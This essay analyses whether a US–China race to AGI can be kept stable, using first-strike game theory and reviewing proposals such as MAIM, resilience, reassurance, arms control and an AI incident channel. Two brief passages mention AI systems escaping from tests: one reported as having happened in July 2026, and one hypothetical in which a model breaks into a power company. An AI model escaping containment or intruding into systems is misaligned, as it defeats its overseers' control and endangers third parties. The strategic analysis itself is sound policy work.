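Beliefs about when AGI will arrive can also undermine an agreement to hold back. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that interact repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each period, a state can comply with mutual restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. The threat of later punishment helps deter cheating, but it weakens as AGI gets closer because there is less time left to punish cheating. If punishment takes a year to have much effect, the threat can deter a state that expects AGI in five years but does little to deter one that expects it in six months.

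The states in the model respond to how close they believe AGI is. If A's leaders wrongly conclude that AGI is six months away, they may start cheating while both countries are still years from it. B may do the same if it shares A's mistake or learns what A believes. A false report that AGI is near could therefore end an agreement that both governments had been keeping.

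## Whether the race and its crises can be kept stable

A false report that AGI is near could lead A's government to cheat on an agreement or attack B's programme. Which it does depends partly on how much each side would gain by moving first. Governments can change the size of that gain before a crisis starts, and strategists worked out much of the reasoning during the Cold War.

### Crisis stability and arms race stability

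In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that nuclear weapons were most dangerous when they gave a large advantage to whichever side started the war. A state with no hostile plans might then attack because it was afraid to wait. Removing that advantage makes a crisis more stable, but it doesn't stop either side from trying to get ahead by building weapons faster.

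Missiles in silos show how a balance can have arms race stability without crisis stability. If two states freeze their forces at 100 missiles each, and each can check that the other builds no more, the arms race is stable. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fired its whole force would destroy only 50 of its rival's missiles. If each missile carries ten, the attacker could destroy all 100 with 20 missiles and have 80 left. The freeze still holds, but both sides now have a strong reason to fire first in a crisis. The United States and Russia agreed in 1993 to give up land-based missiles with multiple warheads for this kind of reason, though the treaty never came into force.

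Missile submarines had the opposite effect. They were so hard to find that neither superpower could expect to escape retaliation, but both kept adding warheads to them.

An AI treaty could have the same flaw as the missile freeze. A and B might agree to freeze their total computing power, then concentrate it in two or three exposed sites that a single attack could destroy.

### The first-strike game

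In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

A small game shows how much this fear depends on the advantage of shooting first. A and B each decide whether to strike the other:

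| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A strikes** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Both sides like peace best. If A thinks the chance that B will strike is *q*, waiting is worth 4(1 − *q*) to A, and striking is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*. Striking is the better choice if *q* is above 50%. If a surprise attack becomes more effective, so that a successful first strike is worth 3.8, A still likes peace best, but striking is the better choice if *q* is above about 17%.

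Suppose each government thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is reckless enough to attack whatever happens. In the first version, both wait and each gets a payoff of 4, while in the second, both strike and each gets 1, even if neither is reckless.

### What AI could do to the payoffs

The game has a general solution. Let *P* be the value of peace, *F* the value of striking a rival that waits, *M* the value when both strike, and *V* what is left for a victim that waited. If peace is better than striking first and *M* is larger than *V*, striking pays when *q* is above:

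(*P* − *F*) / [(*P* − *F*) + (*M* − *V*)]

AI could change each of these values for B:

| Change from the first version of the game | B strikes if it thinks A's chance of striking is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 50% |
| Better hacking raises *F* to 3.8 | 17% |
| Better protection raises *V* to 0.8 | 83% |
| A's growing lead lowers *P* to 3.2 | 17% |
| A's growing lead lowers *P* to 2.8 | 0%: B strikes whatever it expects |

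The last two rows show how a closing window on one side can give both sides a reason to attack. If B expects to become weaker, peace is worth less to it, so it takes less fear of attack to make B strike. Once peace is worth less to B than a first strike, B has a purely preventive reason to attack. A may prefer peace, but if it sees that B is going to strike, it does better to strike too.

The danger of a surprise attack also depends on what it destroys. If A sabotages B's data centres, B may still be able to sabotage A's. B would then lose little by having waited, since *V* would be close to *M*, and fear alone would rarely justify striking first. In this one respect, a sabotage contest is safer than one between vulnerable missile forces. But the advantage of striking first would return if B's AI did most of B's hacking and A's attack shut it down.

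AI could also leave leaders no time to estimate *q*. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns of a "flash war", which he compares to the sudden stock market crash of 2010. In such a war, automated systems, or officials who rely too much on them, would respond to each other so quickly that they would do great harm before anyone understood what was happening. Brundage thinks hotlines could be too slow to stop this unless governments prepared for it. A government could avoid much of this danger by keeping people in charge of retaliation, but that becomes harder if it thinks its rival has automated retaliation.

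### Whether a faster race is safer

Kreps and Brundage disagree about how speed affects these dangers. Kreps starts from what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe. If the second state can't tell defence from offence, it assumes the worst. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks uncertainty will be worse with AI, because progress is hidden in data, code and private computer clusters.

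Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the ambiguous period could be very long. She would like to shorten it, and she expects AGI to make crises easier to manage once it arrives. A government could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what damage sanctions would do at home. If A and B used similar systems, they might make similar forecasts and misread each other less often. She acknowledges that governments could trust such forecasts too much and escalate a crisis because of an error.

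This benefit seems to require that both governments have AGI, or at least share its forecasts. If only A had AGI, A would understand B better than B understood A. That could help A avoid a mistake or find out how far it could push B.

Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He points out that the Cold War became fairly stable only after strategists had spent years developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction and governments had invested heavily in diplomacy. He thinks that with AI, the strategic situation could change completely in weeks or months. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, but it is preventive war unless the rival is about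 to attack.

As evidence that speed already does harm, he cites the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. He also cites a RAND estimate that leading companies are years away from being able to keep out sophisticated state hackers. OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026, which supports his worry about safety, though the company later held back training and no international crisis followed.

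Halving the speed of a race lowers the total risk of a serious crisis only if it cuts the monthly risk by more than half, because the race lasts twice as long. For example, if a one-year race carries a 2% chance of a serious crisis each month, the chance of at least one is about 22%. Over two years, that total rises to about 38% if the monthly chance stays at 2%, and is about the same as before if the monthly chance falls to 1%.

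Kreps has to assume that most of the monthly risk comes from ambiguity and that speed doesn't increase it much. Her argument also requires the race to be visible, but a government in a close race has reason to hide what it is doing. Kreps admits that a state that discloses its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. The collection's editors also ask whether competition would make transparency less likely.

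Brundage has to assume that the monthly risk rises steeply with speed and that governments would use the extra time well. He wants them to agree on safety and security standards, develop ways to check compliance, and give countries and companies reasons to take part. If A and B spent an extra year only building larger data centres, slowing down would add a year of danger and achieve little.

Both arguments favor a visible race over a secret one, and neither supports racing fast in secret. Their disagreement matters most if governments can make progress visible but can't do much about its speed, or if they can slow it but can't observe it.

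### Keeping the race in check with sabotage

In the same collection, Karl Mueller groups the ways of averting preventive attacks into three approaches. A state can protect its AI programme so that attacks would fail, threaten retaliation so that attacking would do its rival more harm than good, or reassure and reward its rival so that it prefers peace. MAIM also relies on threats, but uses them to deter states from racing rather than from attacking.

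In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe MAIM as the situation AI superpowers are already in. They argue that if A tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, B has reason to stop it, because A might use the technology against B or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Since sabotage is fairly easy, they expect A to foresee it and hold back. They say this needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, as long as both sides recognise their situation.

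They do think governments should maintain the balance deliberately. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. For AI, they suggest that states put large data centres away from cities, explain in advance how they would escalate, and agree not to build heavily fortified data centres. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reveal only whether a site complies, would help B tell a dangerous project from an ordinary business. They see the standoff as a temporary period in which states have reason to develop better ways of checking on each other.

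Leaving data centres exposed reduces the pressure on B to act early, because if B can sabotage A's programme as easily next year as today, it has no need to act now. Moving the programme to a fortified site increases that pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues say that building a data centre deep underground can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. If an ordinary one takes a year, B would have three to five years' warning that it was losing its chance to sabotage the programme, and it would be most tempted to act before the site opened.

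But A's progress could close B's window even if A never fortified anything, as Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. If A reaches superintelligence before B acts, A may be able to prevent the sabotage. The threat of sabotage could therefore make A hurry through the last stage of development, the opposite of MAIM's purpose.

Mazarr's deeper criticism is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutually assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on strikes that work. In the first-strike game, this means keeping *F* high, the condition that makes crises dangerous.

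Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that sabotage is far less harmful than nuclear war, and that a victim can usually still retaliate. That is a fair reply for quiet cyberattacks, but a much weaker one for an attack on dozens of data centres, which A might mistake for the start of a general war.

Stability is also harder to maintain because any single rival can decide to act. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state should expect its project to be disabled if even one rival considers it an unacceptable risk, so the most nervous government would effectively set the limit for everyone. Suppose five states can each sabotage A, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging A's project to be intolerable. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%.

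MAIM also conflicts with each government's wish to protect its own AI projects. Mueller expects the United States to try to deter Chinese attacks on its AI companies, and China to try to deter American attacks on its programme. The better they succeed, the less MAIM can restrain either of them. Deterrence would probably work best against large attacks, leaving B mainly with small, deniable ones, which are the least likely to stop a determined A.

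MAIM could therefore stabilise the arms race only if A believed that B would notice its bid, act in time and cause a long delay. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a programme, and Delaney thinks China would more likely than not either miss the danger or fail to interfere effectively. If the threat doesn't restrain A, both sides would have well-prepared plans for sabotage and more reason to suspect each other. MAIM is most useful as a warning that a bid for monopoly could provoke an attack, and is much less reliable as a plan for preventing one.

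### Making attacks less worthwhile

RAND's Rideout strategy is meant to reduce what an attacker can gain. Frelinger and Mueller present it as a way neither to win the race nor to slow it down. It has an advantage over plans that depend on predicting the takeoff, because backup power and spare computing capacity are useful whether the takeoff is fast or slow.

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, also centres on resilience. He would protect society as well as data centres, with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery plans and the ability to keep working when important systems fail. The proposal adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence about AI progress, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

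In the game, resilience raises *V* and lowers *F*. If a victim keeps 0.8 and a successful attacker gets only 2, B should strike only if it is more than 91% sure that A is about to strike, which makes a crisis much more stable. Resilience also gives B less reason to fear being weak for a while, because B expects to survive that period. But resilience does little to stabilise the arms race, since both sides can keep developing better AI as fast as they like.

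Mazarr thinks this is enough because superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single advance will let one side dominate. Some advantages would take years to turn into discoveries or products. He concedes that the situation could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. His proposal is therefore strongest when progress is slow or uneven. In a rapid takeoff, B might doubt that any amount of backup capacity would protect it from what A would soon have.

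Mueller points out that protection requires states to spend money and give up some efficiency in advance, and that leaving a few weak points may make the rest of the investment worthless. Private companies own most American AI infrastructure, and they may resist spending money to prepare for a war they don't expect.

Some kinds of protection also make progress harder to see. Mueller and Mazarr both list concealment as an available measure. If A hides its laboratories, B gains less by attacking because it doesn't know where to aim. But B also knows less about A's progress, and a cautious B acts earlier when it is less sure how much time is left, so hiding the laboratories might bring an attack sooner.

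Mazarr wants the United States to conceal parts of its own AI system and to learn as much as possible about China's. If China followed the same advice, each side would be trying to uncover what the other was trying to hide. Spreading computing power across many known sites avoids this problem, because B can still estimate the total but can't destroy it in one attack. Spare equipment and tested recovery plans also protect A without hiding anything.

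Rideout's other element is developing counters to AI-enabled forces, which B could find harder to interpret. A system that finds and disables enemy drones might look defensive in Washington but threatening in Beijing. Mueller thinks most measures that protect an AI industry add little to a state's power to attack, and that being able to identify who carried out an attack is almost entirely beneficial. Protective measures of this kind and better attribution seem like the best places to start, because they make crises safer without giving B a new reason to race.

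### Making peace less frightening

Reassurance is meant to raise the value of peace, *P*. Mueller treats reassurance as inseparable from deterrence, and suggests that the prospect of decisively losing the race to AGI could make Chinese leaders as desperate as Japan's were in 1941.

He warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences will notice whatever fits their suspicions. Rewards also have to be believable. They tend to work best when the benefits continue as long as the other side behaves well, because then both sides have something to lose by breaking the deal. One of his easiest suggestions is that the leader avoid exaggerating the military power of AGI. But companies seeking investors often have strong reasons to exaggerate it, and governments have only limited influence over what they say.

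The harder question is how A could promise not to abuse an advantage it doesn't have yet. Patell and Guest study this with a game in which A is either restrained or aggressive and B can't tell which. A signals restraint, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B doesn't, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against B.

A costly signal reassures B only if the cost depends on what A does later. Suppose dominating B would be worth 50 units to an aggressive A. If A would lose 60 units by breaking a promise not to do so, even an aggressive A would keep the promise, and B could safely wait. But if A instead spends 60 units at the start to prove its good intentions, an aggressive A would still gain 50 units by dominating B later, because the 60 units are gone either way. An aggressive A also has more to gain than a restrained A from getting through the dangerous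 period without a war, so it has at least as much reason to spend the 60 units.

Finding a penalty that will still matter is difficult. Most promises between states depend on reputation, but a country that dominates the world may not care what others think of it. A large fine could also look trivial if AI had made A much richer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which A's intentions could change. New leaders might take office, or the same leaders might become more aggressive once nobody could resist them.

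In their model, B can tolerate only a limited chance that A turns aggressive. If B would lose 20 units from war and 100 from domination, it should wait only if that chance is 20% or less. Even a promise that completely convinces B about A's present leaders may not be enough if B doubts the next ones.

One possible solution is for A to leave something valuable where others can take it, such as by keeping many of its AI chips in a third country and using them remotely. If A attacked B, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids the problem of when to return a deposit, because the chips can stay abroad indefinitely while A uses them. An aggressive A could try to capture the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked B. Patell and Guest consider the idea speculative and doubt that the United States would accept anything like it today.

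They also discuss making domination technically impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse such requests reliably. B would also need to know that A had no secret system without this restriction, and that the approved systems would not help build one.

More ordinary steps include holding regular talks, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and requiring Congress to approve a first strike. American developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their AI systems should behave. Patell and Guest think each step would probably be inadequate alone. Some could even alarm B. For example, a new policy on AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons were nearly ready.

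Small steps by A could still matter if B is uncertain. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A would gain it if so, and a 60% chance that A would then use it against B. The combined chance is about 22%, just above the 20% at which B would fight. If A's measures lower the last figure to 50%, the combined chance falls to 18% and B waits. The same measures would achieve little if B were already certain that A would dominate it.

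Unlike the other proposals, restraint lowers the pressure on B to act before the window closes without requiring A to slow down or leave itself exposed. Leaving A's position intact also limits how much restraint can ease the arms race, because B might trust A more and still prefer not to depend on A's good behaviour.

### Limiting the race itself

Formal arms control would address the race more directly, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is very poorly suited to it. The same systems have civilian and military uses, so A could disguise military work as ordinary business. Inspectors could check this only by looking closely at A's data, algorithms and plans, which might reveal A's vulnerabilities to B.

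Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel. Its members would agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by using distinct hardware or technical markers that inspectors could check. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems or shut other suppliers out of valuable markets. This could help B count A's AI-enabled weapons. It would help less with the danger B fears most in a takeoff, an AI system that designs better AI systems, because such a system needs no military marker.

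Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for managing the speed of AI progress through outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace, and cooperation between countries. For windows of preventive action, the main benefit of a slower pace is more time to bargain. In the earlier example, a one-year takeoff left B too little time to finish eight months of talks before it had to start its response. A two-year takeoff would leave enough time for two rounds of talks.

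Slowing progress lengthens the period in which something could go wrong, so the proposal depends on the monthly risk falling as well. Outside evaluators could help by finding dangerous behaviour earlier and, if rivals trusted them, by making progress more visible. A pace that both countries could check would address Kreps's concern as well as Brundage's.

The effect of a slowdown depends on who slows down. If A has an eight-month lead and halves its pace while B continues at full speed, B catches up in 16 months. B would have less reason to attack, but A's leaders would see their lead shrinking and might be tempted to stop B. If both slow down equally, neither gains on the other, but each has a reason to cheat. An agreement on pace would therefore need monitoring good enough to catch cheating before the cheater got far ahead, and some limit on the chips and methods a country could store up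 for later.

Brundage thinks a deal on safety could start with interests that rivals already share. Neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI, and both would prefer that smaller states and terrorists not steal the most capable systems. He compares this to nuclear security, where each country might sometimes like to break into the other's command system but generally prefers that system to be secure. To build trust, companies and governments could begin with joint safety research, visits to laboratories and advance notice of major new models.

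### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have taken some early steps. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. China's statement called the talks the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Another exchange was due by November.

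An incident channel could make a crisis more stable by correcting mistaken fears. Suppose an American AI system escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing who had put the chance of an American attack at 5% might now put it at 30%. In the more dangerous version of the first-strike game, that would be enough for them to strike first. A quick explanation that lowered their estimate to 10% would make waiting the better choice again.

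The explanation has to be believable, which is difficult because an attacker could also claim its attack was an accident. The two sides could prepare by agreeing on what evidence they would share, such as records of what the AI system did and proof that its operators had shut it down. Brundage notes that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how easily they could misjudge each other. It would be better to set up a channel before a comparable AI crisis, though it would be of little use in a flash war that ended before anyone could call.

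Regular talks could also make peace more attractive to both sides, which is why Mueller recommends them even between intense rivals. He thinks it is a mistake to expect AI to transform the world in a few years while assuming that relations between the United States and China will stay the same. But reporting accidents does not limit research. China could believe everything the United States told it about an escaped AI system and still fear what American laboratories would build next.
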